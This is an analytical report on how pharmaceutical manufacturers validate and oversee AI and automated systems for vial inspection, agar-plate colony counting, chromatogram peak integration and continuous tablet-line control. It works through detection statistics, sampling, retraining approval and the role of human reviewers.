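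*Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use*, an ECA guide (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025), recommends that an inspector look at each container for about five seconds against a white background and five against a black one, turning it gently to move any particles. People still miss many particles. Gassenbauer cites a detection rate of about 4 percent for a 50-micrometre particle in a 10 ml vial of clear liquid. Detection also depends on the particle's colour and shape, the liquid and the glass, so no single size separates visible particles from invisible ones.

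In 1980, Julius Knapp and Harold Kushner proposed a way to deal with this. A panel of qualified inspectors examines every vial in a kit many times. If five inspectors each examine a vial ten times and reject it in 42 of the 50 inspections, its detection probability is 84 percent. Vials above 70 percent form the "reject zone", those between 30 and 70 percent the "grey zone", and the rest the "accept zone". In practice, a particle counts as visible if it puts the vial in the reject zone. The firm then calculates the average rejection rate across the reject zone, and a machine has to match or beat it.

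A machine can reject defective vials more often than human inspectors on average but still miss some defects more often. If inspectors reject three vials 100, 84 and 74 percent of the time, their average is 86 percent. A machine that rejects the same vials 100, 100 and 60 percent of the time averages 87 percent and passes, although it does worse on the third vial. If that vial is cracked and the others contain particles, the machine is better than the inspectors at finding particles but worse at finding cracks. Posset and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing people and machines within each category of defect, though they don't require a comparison for each container.

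The human benchmark is also fairly lenient, because a machine could miss 14 percent of the defects in this reject zone and still match the inspectors. A firm can set a stricter target, and probably should for critical defects.

The share of defective containers in the kit also matters. Posset and colleagues advise a maximum of 25 percent, and report that firms typically use about 10 percent so that inspectors don't reject too readily. Real batches usually contain far fewer defects. Inspectors who expect one bad vial in ten may look harder than those who expect one in a thousand, so the kit may overstate how well they do in routine work. That would make the comparison harder for the machine, but it would also make the remaining manual checks look more reliable than they are.

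### Qualification, fatigue and breaks

Under the ECA guide, new inspectors have their eyesight and colour vision tested, practise on kits containing all kinds of defects, and work beside an experienced colleague who inspects the same units. They then take a test in which they must find every critical defect, such as a crack that could let in bacteria, and a preset share of the major ones. They must also keep false rejects (good units they reject) below a limit of perhaps 5 to 10 percent. The guide calls for a new test at least every 12 months, while ECA Academy's *Questions and Answers on the Topic "Visual Inspection"* recommends one every three to six months.

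According to ECA Academy's *Questions & Answers on Manual Visual Inspection (MVI)*, Annex 1 requires the test to take account of worst-case conditions, including inspection time, line speed, container size and fatigue. Posset and colleagues doubt that a test can reproduce fatigue, because people whose jobs depend on the result are nervous and adrenaline counteracts tiredness. They add that inspectors who take proper breaks should not be tired at the end of a shift.

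The point about adrenaline is plausible, but it counts against relying on the test. If inspectors are more alert during the test than at work, their scores overstate how well they usually detect defects. A firm could get a better estimate by slipping vials with known defects into ordinary shifts, provided that it can reliably remove them afterwards.

ECA Academy's *Effects of the Annex 1 draft on 100% inspection of Parenterals* noted that the draft of the current Annex 1 asked only for "frequent" breaks for inspectors. Posset and colleagues suggest 30 minutes of inspection followed by at least five minutes of rest, for a total of no more than four hours. They report that firms' inspection periods range from 20 to 60 minutes.

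### Missed defects and false rejects

Two figures describe a classifier's errors. Sensitivity is the share of defective vials it rejects, and specificity is the share of good vials it accepts.

Suppose a batch of 100,000 vials contains 100 defective ones, and the model has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 98 percent. It catches 95 defective vials and misses five. It also rejects 2 percent of the 99,900 good vials, or 1,998. About 95 percent of the vials it rejects are therefore good.

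Firms accept such losses because they set their machines to catch as many defects as possible. Rule-based machines are particularly poor at distinguishing particles from air bubbles and cracks from scratches. An Amgen scientist told Packaging Connections that most inspection machines detect defects very effectively but their false rejects are a significant cost.

Having people recheck rejected vials to recover good ones can save money, but it can also return defective vials to the batch, and it can't find defective vials that the machine has already accepted. Suppose the machine rejects 95 defective vials and accepts five. If the people rechecking the rejects recognise 85 percent of the defective ones, they will return 14 to the batch, raising the number of missed defects from five to 19.

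Posset and colleagues advise against re-inspecting rejected containers, except for those in a "grey channel", which collects units with an unclear result. If an image could show either a particle or a bubble, for example, someone can let the vial stand until any bubbles have gone and then inspect it again. The grey channel resembles the "undecided" result in draft Annex 22. The firm has to show during validation that the second inspection works. It should also limit how many units go into the channel, because sending most rejects there would amount to the re-inspection that Posset and colleagues advise against.

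### What the published comparisons show

The main commercial argument for neural networks is that they reject fewer good vials without missing more bad ones. Veillon, Shabushnig and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Machine Learning to the Visual Inspection of Filled Injectable Drug Products*, say that studies have found both better detection and fewer false rejects than with conventional tools. Their abstract gives no figures, and they work mostly for drug makers and suppliers of inspection machines and software.

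Gassenbauer's thesis reports some results, mostly from older studies. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues used a neural network to look for particles in individual images of liquid injections. Tracking movement across a series of images as well improved average precision, a score that reflects both misses and false alarms, by 12 percent. In 2019, Tsay and Li used several pictures of each vial to classify 85 to 90 percent of freeze-dried products correctly. In a thesis also on freeze-dried products, Peter Tran suggested that neural networks could cut the need for manual inspection from 30 percent to about 6 percent.

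These results do not establish that a network meets the standard in Annex 1. Zhao and colleagues compared one computer method with another, and Tran's figure is about workload. Tsay and Li report the percentage of vials classified correctly, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many were defective. In a batch with one defective vial in 1,000, a model that accepted every vial would be 99.9 percent correct. In his discussion of inspection errors, Gassenbauer cites no trial in which people, a rule-based machine and a neural network all inspected the same vials. Firms that use networks in the EU should at least have compared them with people, since Annex 1 requires it, but they have little reason to publish the results.

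Veillon and colleagues also argue that a firm can freeze the model and apply existing qualification strategies unchanged. This is reasonable insofar as a test kit measures results, whatever produced them. But engineers who wrote a rule can often predict which defects it will miss. They have less basis for predicting what a neural network will miss, so the kit needs more variety.

### How many defective vials a test needs

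Suppose a firm wants to show that its model detects at least 95 percent of cracked vials. If the true rate were exactly 95 percent, the chance of catching 59 different cracked vials in a row would be 0.95 to the 59th power, or 4.8 percent. So if the model catches all 59, the firm can claim at least 95 percent detection with 95 percent confidence. To claim at least 99 percent detection with the same confidence, the model would have to catch 299 out of 299.

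If each batch contains ten cracked vials, a model that detects 95 percent of them misses one every two batches on average, and a model that detects 99 percent misses one every ten batches.

If the firm allows for one miss, it needs 93 cracked vials instead of 59, or 473 instead of 299. It has to choose the number in advance, because it can't claim 95 percent confidence if it keeps adding vials until the model passes. Even a good model can fail, since one that detects 99 percent of cracks has only a 55 percent chance of catching all 59.

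These numbers apply to each type of defect separately. A firm that recognises 20 types needs 1,180 defective vials to show 95 percent detection for all of them, and 5,980 to show 99 percent. Pooling the types requires far fewer vials but can be misleading. Suppose a kit has 296 vials with particles and three with cracks, and the model catches all 299. The firm has shown 99 percent detection for that mixture. For cracks alone, three detections out of three support a claim of only 37 percent detection with the same confidence.

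Repeated inspections do not solve this problem. Posset and colleagues recommend running a qualification kit at least ten times. Ten runs with six cracked vials can produce 60 detections, but the firm has still tested only six cracks, which is well short of the 59 mark. Detecting all six supports a claimed detection rate of only about 61 percent. The repeats show whether the machine is consistent, for example when a particle floats to a different part of the vial, but not how well it would detect a crack with a different shape.

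Firms can make more defective samples on purpose. MVTec's *AI-powered machine vision automates quality inspection in the pharmaceutical industry*, a software supplier's account of the Aspen project, describes data sets of good and deliberately altered ampoules. ECA Academy's *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)* sensibly accepts artificial samples if they reliably represent the real product. This is harder to establish for a neural network because, if a technician makes every crack with the same tool, the network may learn the marks of that tool. Someone who has seen real cracks from the filling line has to judge whether the artificial ones are similar enough.

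Draft Annex 22 would let a firm that still has too few examples of defects leave the decision to a person, but that wouldn't work at 300 vials a minute. The firm would have to slow the line, collect more defective vials, or accept a weaker claim about the classifier's performance and rely on other controls, such as preventing cracks.

### The work that remains for people

People have to decide what counts as a defect before anyone can train a model to find it. A3P's *Should a visual inspection expert also be a vision system technical expert* assigns the inspection expert tasks such as choosing the defects to look for, determining the reject zone and dealing with unusual particles. These decisions require knowing how the line produces particles and what those particles might do to a patient, which a vendor's software engineers are unlikely to know.

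Labelling depends on the same knowledge. In Gassenbauer's invented example, a model labels 35 of 100 cracked vials as scratched. A crack can make the medicine unsterile, while a scratch may be only cosmetic, so a firm that accepts scratched vials would release all 35. Labellers who confuse cracks with scratches can cause the same error, and the test won't reveal it if they also labelled the test pictures. In the Aspen project, MVTec's experts refined the labelled images. The drug maker's own experts should check such changes.

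After the machine has finished, people inspect a random sample of the vials it accepted. Posset and colleagues set a limit of zero critical defects in this sample. If the sample exceeds a limit, someone usually has to re-inspect the whole accepted batch and take a second sample. Gassenbauer explains that firms mostly do this sampling by hand because people are better than machines at noticing unexpected, rare or new defects. If a new batch of stoppers sheds blue fibres, for example, an inspector can recognise them as a defect without having seen any before.

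Like the final test of a tablet batch, this sample seldom reveals rare defects, however good the inspectors are. If they check 500 vials from each batch and the model misses every instance of a new defect that affects one vial in 10,000, they would need about 20 batches on average to find an affected vial. Trends over many batches help, though slowly, and Posset and colleagues suggest using them as continuous evidence that the machine still works.

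Drift, such as a fading lamp or a camera slipping out of position, needs faster checks, so firms run a smaller "functional" kit before and after each batch. Under the ECA guide, this kit may contain mostly obvious defects, such as big particles and empty containers. These confirm that the cameras and the reject mechanism work, but a fading lamp could hide hairline cracks long before it hides a big particle. Adding a few faint defects would make the kit more useful.

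Annex 1 also requires tests with defective units at regular intervals during the batch. Burazer and colleagues, who work for Takeda, Sanofi, CSL Behring and Merck, object to stopping the machine at fixed times. Each test means clearing the line, running the test kit, counting its vials back out and restarting, and a defective vial could end up among the product. They would repeat the test only after events such as a breakdown or unplanned maintenance, and otherwise rely on the machine's alarms for light intensity and camera position.

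The risk of a mix-up is real, and the alarms should detect a faded lamp sooner than an hourly test would. But the alarms monitor only the machine, so they can miss changes in the vials. If the glass supplier changes the curve of the vial's base, the model will receive different images even though the lamp and cameras stay within their limits. Testing less often also leaves more product in doubt when a test fails. At 300 vials a minute, a failed test at the end of an eight-hour run puts 144,000 vials in question.

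The reject rate can reveal both kinds of change. At a normal rate of 2 percent, a shift of half a percentage point stands out after 10,000 vials, which takes about 33 minutes. The firm should watch for falls as well as rises, and a limit on the maximum reject rate will not flag a fall. Fewer rejects may mean that the filling line has improved or that the model has stopped detecting some defects, so a person has to inspect some of the accepted vials to find out which.

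## Reading agar plates and chromatograms in the quality control laboratory

A quality control laboratory works slowly enough for a person to look at every result. A microbiologist can re-examine an agar plate, and a chemist can reopen a chromatogram, the trace that shows how much of each substance a sample contains. At the October 2023 meeting, AstraZeneca presented a machine that reads the plates, and the German company Merck KGaA presented a neural network that measures the peaks in the traces. The two systems' errors turn up in different places, so the best way for people to review their results differs too.

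### Counting colonies from the cleanroom

Staff in a sterile medicines factory leave some plates of nutrient agar open to the air and press others against surfaces. They then incubate the plates for several days, during which a single microbe can grow into a visible colony. A microbiologist counts the colonies and enters the number in a computer system. Under Annex 1, plates from areas where vials stand open should show no growth, so the difference between zero colonies and one matters more in those areas than the difference between 20 and 25.

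Typically, more than 95 percent of plates show no growth, according to an interview with the machine's supplier in rapidmicrobiology, which also describes two independent readings of each plate as best practice. The FDA also recommends two counts, according to Bioprocess Online (2023), and periodically criticises laboratories in warning letters because operators' counts differ or do not match the records.

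AstraZeneca reads agar plates with the APAS Independence, a machine from Clever Culture Systems, an Australian company formerly called LBT Innovations. The machine photographs each plate, counts the colonies and sorts the plates. *Case Study* (Winson, 2023), a presentation by the company's quality director, explains that the machine's model assigns every pixel of the photograph to a category, which it learned from images that microbiologists labelled. The model stays fixed after validation. The count goes straight into a data system, where staff follow trends, review the results and release them. The machine handles 200 plates an hour, according to *Automated plate reading start-up lands AstraZeneca and Bristol Myers Squibb* (Bullimore, 2025). Finance News Network's *Clever Culture Systems targets expansion with global pharmaceutical customers* reports that AstraZeneca began funding the pharmaceutical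 version in January 2023 and has since bought 12 machines.

In Winson's diagram, the workflow sends plates with growth to a person and releases results without growth. Someone may still approve those results in the data system, and in the United States a second person has to review laboratory records. But that reviewer sees a list of zeros, so they can notice a missing plate or a wrong location but would have to open the photograph to notice a colony that the machine missed.

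AstraZeneca wanted to know whether regulators would still require a second check, or verification of a percentage of the negative results, once it had validated the machine. EMA's report of the meeting does not include an answer.

### What "no missed plates" means

The supplier, Clever Culture Systems, has since reported a validation in which the machine missed no plate with growth. The validation used more than 35,000 images, 40,000 readings by microbiologists and nine species of microbe (*AstraZeneca Purchases Five APAS® Independence Instruments*, 2024). MTPConnect (2025) reports that a later study of contact plates, which staff press against surfaces, used more than 20,000 images and also found no false negatives.

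These totals do not show how strong the evidence is, because only plates with growth can reveal a miss. As with cracked vials, it takes about 300 separate plates with growth and no misses to support a miss rate below 1 percent, and about 3,000 to support a rate below 0.1 percent. The 2024 summary does not report how many separate plates had growth, or what share of those had just one small colony.

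A more informative poster from a clinical laboratory, by Koshy, Williams and colleagues, compared the machine with biomedical scientists on patients' culture plates. The scientists agreed with all 3,459 of the machine's negative results. The machine flagged another 260 plates, of which only 43 were positive, so people would have had to read 7 percent of the plates. With so few positives, however, even a perfect score supports only the claim that the machine flags at least about 93 percent of positive plates. The result may also not carry over to cleanrooms, because hospitals look for particular bacteria, whereas a cleanroom plate may grow anything.

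AstraZeneca staff ran an AI-powered automated colony counter alongside qualified microbiologists for several months in routine use. Gravett, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Application of a High Throughput Automated Colony Counting System Powered by AI*, describe a process in which "false negatives results could not be tolerated", but their abstract gives no figures. AstraZeneca had paid for the machine's development, so it was hardly neutral, although it had good reason to find faults before relying on the machine.

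At Bristol Myers Squibb, Hester evaluated the same machine and reported an accuracy of at least 70 percent for most of the organisms tested. If accuracy means the machine's count as a share of the manual count, the machine might count seven colonies on a plate that has ten. That could be acceptable for following a trend, but less so when the count is near a limit. Bristol Myers Squibb decided to use the machine for GMP work, relying on the supplier's validation of the AI and qualifying the instrument at its own site. This saves work, but the supplier's nine species may not include the mould that lives in a particular factory's drains, so the site's microbiologists should add plates from their own cleanrooms to the test.

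Other models also perform worse on unusual plates. *Beyond Human Performance* (2026) describes a colony counter trained on more than 50,000 of GSK's plate images. The model had a detection rate of 99 percent, with 2 percent false positives and 0.6 percent false negatives, but it did worse on plates with contamination, plastic artefacts or poor optical clarity. A firm could therefore send every blurred or damaged plate to a person, whatever count the model gives.

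### People as the reference

All these comparisons use human readings as the correct answer, but people disagree. Suppose three microbiologists count 9, 10 and 12 colonies on a plate where the action limit is 10. Whether the plate reaches the limit depends on who counts it. A machine count of 11 would be within the human range but could still be wrong.

AstraZeneca asked regulators to set a minimum standard for "equivalent or better", given how subjective counting is. It considered a comparison with its current process more relevant than the pharmacopoeia's chapters on alternative methods, because the microbes grow on the same agar and only the reading changes. That description is fair, but the comparison still needs to be demanding, since Annex 1, as quoted by bioMérieux (2025), permits automated monitoring methods after validation has shown that they are equivalent or superior to the established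 ones.

Reading plates by eye, the established method, may be an easy standard for automated systems to meet. In *Digitalization and Automation of the Environmental Monitoring Process*, bioMérieux, which sells a competing machine, claims that laboratories have read plates this way for decades without truly assessing performance. LabLogic's *Reliable automated environmental monitoring in pharmaceutical QC*, from another supplier, says that the industry reports risks of 5 to 10 percent in plate reading. Both companies benefit from making human readers look bad, but the FDA has also cited firms over the qualification of microbiologists who count plates, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Evolving Validation Strategies for AI-based Colony Detection using the APAS® Independence*.

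A laboratory can often use a physical test to settle disagreements about whether a plate shows growth. If the machine flags a speck that two people dismissed, someone can transfer it to fresh agar and see whether it grows, which an air bubble will not. Without this step, the laboratory would count the machine's result as a false positive whenever it found a colony that both readers had missed.

### Reviewing only the flagged plates

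Suppose a laboratory reads 10,000 plates a month and 200 of them have growth. The machine has a sensitivity of 98 percent and a specificity (the share of empty plates it passes) of 97 percent.

| | Growth | No growth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, so a person looks | 196 | 294 | 490 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 9,506 | 9,510 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

A person who reviews only the flagged plates sees 490 of the 10,000. They can remove all 294 false alarms, and their corrected results will look excellent. But they never see the four plates the machine missed, so more skill or more time per plate would not help them find those.

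The machine's four misses may still be an improvement. If a single reader misses 5 percent of plates with growth, that reader misses ten of the 200 each month. If two readers each miss 5 percent independently, both miss the same plate only once every two months. Real readers' errors are not independent, because a faint colony at the edge of the plate is hard for both to see, so the true figure for a pair lies between these two. A firm that wants to replace two readers with the machine needs to know how many plates the pair actually misses.

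Sampling the unflagged plates is a poor way to find individual misses, just as sampling accepted vials is a poor way to find rare defects. If someone reads 500 of the 9,510 unflagged plates at random, they have only a 19 percent chance of including at least one of the four missed plates. For a 95 percent chance they would have to read about 5,000, which gives up half the labour saved. Finding no misses in a sample of 500 is also weak evidence that the machine misses few plates, because that result is compatible with about 55 missed plates among the 9,510, which would put the machine's sensitivity at 78 percent.

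Random sampling is much better at detecting a breakdown. If a dirty lens cut the machine's sensitivity to 50 percent, it would miss 100 plates, and a sample of 500 would almost certainly include at least one of them. A modest sample is therefore a sensible way to check the machine, but not the batch.

The laboratory can address missed plates more directly in two other ways. As with vials, it can mix known positives, in this case plates with a single colony, into the normal stream. It learns more about sensitivity from sixty of these than from thousands of random negatives. It can also have a person read every plate from the places where one colony matters most. If 1,000 of the 10,000 plates come from the zone with open vials, reading all of them brings the total read by a person to fewer than 1,500, which is still 85 percent less than reading every plate.

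The person who checks a plate should not know what the machine decided. Winson describes a validation proposed by AstraZeneca in which, at the second stage, the machine sorts the plates, a human reader checks them, and the laboratory tracks the rate of corrections. A reader who takes a plate from the "no growth" pile already knows what to expect, so a low correction rate could mean either that the machine is accurate or that the reader trusts it. Mixing the piles and hiding the machine's count before the check would help the laboratory distinguish between these explanations.

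### Keeping the photographs

EMA reports that AstraZeneca recommended keeping the plate images in the instrument's database until someone has reviewed and approved the results, and then discarding them. Winson's later slides propose keeping them until batch release. Laboratories already discard plates after people have read them, and the count serves as the raw data. Storing some 30,000 images a month also raises sustainability concerns, and transferring them all to the data system with the results would slow that system down.

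The comparison with manual reading is accurate but incomplete. When two microbiologists read a plate, both see it before it is discarded, but when the machine classifies a plate as negative, the photograph may be all that anyone can examine later. Suppose the laboratory discovers in June that the machine has been failing to detect a pale yeast since March. If the laboratory has kept the photographs, staff can search three months of negatives for the yeast instead of guessing which batches it affected.

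If storage space is short, it would be better to keep all images from the most critical locations and a random sample of the other negatives than to keep only the photographs that show growth. A person has already examined the plates with growth, and any growth the software missed would be in the deleted images.

Storing the images does not seem prohibitively expensive. Assuming each image is 10 megabytes, 30,000 images a month take up 300 gigabytes, and a firm can archive them separately so that they do not slow the data system. The clinical version of the machine saves images for 45 days, according to Thermo Fisher Scientific's *AI-enabled IVD culture plate imaging, reading and reporting*. Cleanroom Technology's *Astrazeneca chooses LBT to develop automated microbial QC product* presented the image of each plate as an advantage because it makes results more traceable. The regulators at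 the 2023 meeting did not set a storage period, but said that the need for storage depends on how a firm uses the data and how critical the data are.

### Where a peak begins and ends

In liquid chromatography, a pump pushes a dissolved sample through a packed column. Different substances pass through at different speeds, and a detector at the far end records each one as a peak. The area under a peak indicates the amount of that substance. To measure the area, a person or software has to decide where the peak starts and ends and where the baseline runs beneath it, a step called peak integration.

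Where an analyst marks the end of a peak can decide whether a batch passes. Suppose a medicine may contain at most 0.50 percent of an impurity. The main peak has an area of 9,948 units and the impurity peak 52, so the impurity makes up 0.52 percent and the batch fails. If the analyst moves the end of the impurity peak slightly to the left, cutting off four units, the result is 0.48 percent and the batch passes. The analyst may have had a good reason, such as a drifting baseline, or may have wanted the batch to pass. A column in Chromatography Online discusses how reviewers and inspectors can detect manipulated integration.

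Conventional software integrates peaks using rules and thresholds. Kensert, Bosten and colleagues note in *Convolutional neural network for automated peak detection in reversed-phase liquid chromatography* that people often have to inspect the results and correct them by hand. The software's settings also affect the results. An expert quoted in Healthcare in Europe's *AI raises reliability for peak detection in mass spectrometry* says that someone with little experience may be unable to judge whether a detected peak is adequate.

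Merck KGaA built its network for this step and told the meeting that past GMP inspections had found the processing of chromatographic data inadequate. The underlying article, by Satwekar and colleagues (2023), is cited in Pirok, *Resolving Separation Issues with Computational Methods, Part 2*. A network that integrates every sample in the same way prevents analysts from adjusting one inconvenient peak. But if analysts habitually trimmed impurity peaks in the training examples, the network can learn to trim them consistently.

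### Testing in calendar order

Merck tested its network with rolling-window cross-validation on data ordered by calendar time. In a simple version, developers train a model on chromatograms from January to June and test it on those from July, then train it on February to July and test it on August, and so on. Each test uses data from after the training period, as in real use.

This is stricter than testing on a random sample of a year's chromatograms. Columns wear out, so peaks gradually broaden and shift. A random split would put traces from the same worn column, perhaps from the same afternoon, in both the training and the test data. The model would then appear to handle wear well because its training data included the same wear.

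Testing in calendar order also has limits. It shows how the model would have performed on last year's changes, but next year may bring a new impurity. Each window also produces a different trained model, so good results across ten windows are evidence for the training method, and the firm still has to test the version it puts into use.

AstraZeneca's supplier locks the trained model, so the same photograph should always produce the same count. Merck uses "locked" to describe the architecture, the network's overall design. It retrains the network for new data, methods and molecules with almost no changes to the hyperparameters (settings that engineers choose before training), so the parameters that determine where a peak ends can change. Under draft Annex 22, each version could still count as static if Merck freezes it before use, but a locked architecture does not show that Merck does so.

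### Can performance replace an explanation?

Merck accepts that its network's decisions are hard to explain, so it instead proposes "operational performance assurance", which means rigorously evaluating how well the system works in operation. This proposal is more convincing for peak integration than it would be for many other uses, such as predicting tablet dissolution, because a chemist can check the network's output by eye. The network marks peak boundaries on the trace, and a chemist can see that a boundary cuts through the middle of a peak without knowing why the network put it there.

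It depends, however, on the firm measuring errors separately for small peaks and overlapping peaks, and counting how often an error changes the decision on a batch. The network's total peak area can be within 0.1 percent of the chemist's and the decision can still be wrong. In the example above, the total is 10,000 units, so an error of 0.1 percent is ten units, more than enough to turn the failing impurity result into a pass.

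To test peak-integration software, a laboratory needs a reference that is better than one analyst's opinion, and two projects offer different approaches. Walter, Helbig and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See Peaks*, trained a network on millions of synthetic chromatograms from a simulator they had calibrated to routine data on antibodies and similar molecules. The developers of a simulation know where each peak lies because they placed it, but real samples may contain shapes that the simulator never produces. *Improvement of Peak Integration in Capillary Electrophoresis* offers 227 difficult traces from a related technique, which several experts integrated individually before agreeing on reference limits. A laboratory can use such a set to test its software and its analysts against the same standard. The project mostly ignored where the samples came from, but according to the paper this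 knowledge is essential for meaningful integration in routine work, so a chemist who knows the product still has to judge the unusual cases.

Performance figures are least useful when something new appears, because nobody has measured performance on it. If the network has learned to mark peaks only at the times when known impurities usually emerge, it could score well for years and then miss a new impurity that emerges at another time. Feature attribution during testing might reveal this problem, and draft Annex 22 calls for it where applicable. The laboratory might also find the problem with a simpler test, by adding a known substance that emerges at an unusual time. Measured performance can make up for a missing explanation in the conditions that the firm has tested, so there is good reason to test unusual conditions deliberately.

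Merck lists a human in the loop among its system's features, but EMA's report does not describe what the person does. A sensible reviewer would concentrate on results that could cross a limit if a peak boundary moved slightly. Software can find these by shifting each boundary a little and recalculating. The reviewer should also enlarge the vertical scale and check the parts of the trace where the network marked nothing. If the main peak is 20 centimetres high on the screen, an equally wide impurity peak at 0.1 percent is only 0.2 millimetres high. For a random sample of chromatograms, a second chemist should set the boundaries without seeing the network's.

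### Who approves a retrained model

Merck expects that unpredictable changes in the data may require frequent retraining. It wants to handle retraining within its own quality system and suggests that regulators classify each retraining as a low, medium or high change according to how much hyperparameter tuning it involves.

Merck's scheme rates a change by the engineers' effort, but it should rate it by the effect on results. Suppose a laboratory retrains the network with the same settings but adds 2,000 chromatograms in which one analyst trimmed the impurity peaks. Merck's scheme would rate this as a low change, yet it could cause failing batches to pass. The FDA suggested a better approach at the meeting, based on its guidance on near-infrared methods, where the reporting category depends on the impact of the model, the impact of the change on the model, and how the company manages changes.

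Neither EMA's report nor draft Annex 22 specifies who must approve a retrained model, but existing GMP duties suggest that the quality unit should. It already approves revised test procedures, and a retrained model is similar because it changes how the laboratory calculates a result. The quality unit will rarely be able to judge the network alone, so the chemist responsible for the method should first check which chromatograms were used for training and who set the peak boundaries in them. A data scientist should confirm that the test data were kept separate from the training data. Whoever retrained the model should not be the only person to judge whether the retraining worked. Regulators would also need to approve the change if it altered anything registered in the marketing authorisation.

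The most useful document for these people would be a comparison of the old and new software versions on the same archived chromatograms. A fall in average impurity from 0.46 to 0.44 percent looks trivial, but if 12 results that used to fail now pass, the chemist has to examine those 12 traces and decide which version was right. A laboratory that discards its plate photographs has to photograph a fresh set of plates before it can compare versions of its colony counter in the same way.

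Firms can agree much of this in advance. Winson suggests a plan that sets out what triggers a change to the plate reader and how the firm will make, test and approve the change before use. For chromatography, the plan should also forbid retraining the model in response to a single failed batch while the investigation is open. Otherwise the laboratory could keep retraining it until the batch passed, and each version would have good performance figures.

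## Steering a continuous tablet line with process models

Staff can wait an hour for a second opinion on an agar plate, but a continuous tablet line turns powder into tablets without a break. Material keeps moving towards the tablet press while someone considers a model's advice. The time a person needs to respond therefore limits which decisions a firm can leave to that person.

At the October 2023 meeting, the Austrian Research Center Pharmaceutical Engineering (RCPE) presented a control scheme for one such line, the ConsiGma-25 from the equipment maker GEA. Software adjusts the settings and discards bad material, while algorithms that RCPE calls "human-in-the-loop" send suggestions to the operator.

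### RCPE's control scheme

The line works powder and water together between two rotating screws to form granules, then dries the granules and presses them into tablets. Celikovic, Poms and colleagues (2023) explain in *Control oriented modeling of twin-screw granulation in the ConsiGmaTM-25 production plant* that very fine granules can clog the dryer's filters and that granule size affects how fast the tablets dissolve.

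The team fitted a laser probe at the granulator's outlet, which measures passing granules and gives a reading every second. Another probe uses Raman spectroscopy, which identifies substances by how they scatter light. Every 20 seconds, a statistical calibration turns the Raman spectrum into estimates of the granules' drug and water content.

The drug estimate had a typical error of 0.20 percentage points. The granules should contain 4.12 percent drug (these trials used a harmless substitute), so one reading can hardly distinguish a correct mixture from one with 5 percent less drug than intended. Averaging 15 readings would cut the random error to about 0.05 points if the errors are independent, but 15 readings take five minutes, so some of the delay occurs before anyone asks a person for a decision.

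EMA's report describes the granule-size model as a neural network, but the version that Celikovic and colleagues published is simpler. It predicts the average size by blending the outputs of 15 linear equations, each suited to a different region of operating conditions. Its inputs are the last few values of the water-to-powder ratio and granule size. In 11 trial runs, raising the water from 18 to 30 percent of the powder's weight increased the average size from about 1.2 to 3.0 mm. The trials did not confirm any effect of screw speed, temperature or feed rate, so the team left them out of the model.

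A predictive controller uses this model to choose the settings. At each step it calculates how different amounts of water would change the granules over the next short period, applies the best option, and repeats the calculation with new measurements. Based on the trial runs, correcting granules that are 0.3 mm too large requires about 2 percentage points less water.

The dryer needs a different model. Commercial dryers lack thorough online measurement of moisture, according to *End-Point Prediction of Granule Moisture in a ConsiGmaTM-25 Segmented Fluid Bed Dryer* (Rehrl, Sacher and colleagues, 2020), so RCPE estimates the moisture from physical laws and process data. A conference abstract, *Modeling, Simulation and Control of Twin-Screw-Granulation and Fluid-Bed-Drying* (2022), reports that the control system stops drying as soon as the estimate reaches the target.

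The controller can't correct everything, so the scheme also checks for faults by comparing predicted and measured granule size. In one validation run the two diverged because the actual water flow differed from the setting given to the model. Celikovic and colleagues expect a faulty feeder or an unusual powder to have a similar effect. Their follow-up paper, *Development and Application of Control Concepts for Twin-Screw Wet Granulation* (Celikovic, Poms and colleagues, 2024), adds a digital assistant for disturbances that the controller can't correct but an operator can remove.

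An operator cannot tell from a mismatch between predicted and measured granule size whether the process, the model or the probe is at fault. In *Critical insights into real-time granule size characterisation during segmented fluid-bed drying*, Bungău and Salman (2025) put a probe from the same manufacturer in the dryer of a ConsiGma-25 and found that granule size was not the only influence on its readings. A useful suggestion to the operator would therefore include the predicted size, the measured size and the actual water flow. The operator could then check the pump and the probe instead of simply trusting or rejecting the software's diagnosis.

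RCPE also proposes using the size model in place of the laser probe, for instance when the Raman probe takes up the space at the outlet. This saves a sensor but removes the measurement used to check the model. Feeding the Raman probe's water reading into the model would restore some protection, because the model's size estimates could then reflect the effect of a faulty pump. They still wouldn't account for powder with finer grains than usual.

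### Results from the line

RCPE developed the algorithms in simulation and then tested them on the real line by causing selected disturbances. EMA reports, without giving figures, that the line handled these disturbances better and produced less waste than in standard operation, where the settings stay constant.

The EU-funded project behind the work reported that its pharmaceutical case used 10 to 20 percent less raw material and 7 to 8 percent less energy, depending on the product, according to CORDIS's *Cognitive Automation Platform for European PRocess Industry digital transformation*. These are the project's own results, and it describes most of its solutions, across three industries, as prototypes.

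The savings suggest that automatic control is worthwhile, but they don't show how well the human part of the scheme worked. CORDIS has no figures on how quickly operators responded to suggestions or how often the suggestions were right. Testing with deliberate disturbances also favours the system, because the researchers could choose ones that their fault detection was designed to recognise.

### Two kilograms in five minutes

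If a line makes 25 kg an hour and an operator takes five minutes to approve a correction, the line makes about 2.1 kg in the meantime, enough for some 8,300 tablets of 250 mg each.

Whether those tablets could reach a patient depends on where the granules go during the five minutes. If the line sends them to waste as soon as it detects the fault, the firm loses 2.1 kg of material because of the operator's delay. If the line keeps sending them to the press until the operator approves the discard, the firm has to find the affected tablets later.

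Discarding should therefore start automatically. The firm also has to leave enough distance between the probe and the discard valve. Suppose the software takes a minute to act because it waits for three Raman readings in a row. If granules take 90 seconds to travel from the probe to the valve, the valve can catch the first bad ones. If they take only 40 seconds, about 140 g get past, and the firm has to remove the corresponding tablets further down the line, plus a margin on either side because material mixes as it moves.

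The decision to resume collection is better suited to a person than the decision to discard, because a mistaken restart can put bad tablets into the batch, while a mistaken discard wastes granules. The operator can check that the pump works, and the software can require a run of good readings before it accepts the restart. False alarms still matter, because one unnecessary five-minute discard every hour would throw away 8 percent of the output.

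The same reasoning applies to the other actions on the line.

| Action | What happens while the line waits for approval | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Change the water slightly | Granule size moves further from the target | The controller acts, within preset limits on the amount and speed of the change |
| Discard granules outside the limits | Bad granules reach the press | The valve acts at once and the operator gets an alarm |
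| End the drying | Granules become too dry | The controller acts, with a maximum drying time as a backup |
| Clean a probe or repair a feeder | The controller works from bad data | The operator acts, while the line discards material or holds safe settings |
| Resume collection after a fault | Possibly good granules go to waste | The operator approves, after checking the cause |
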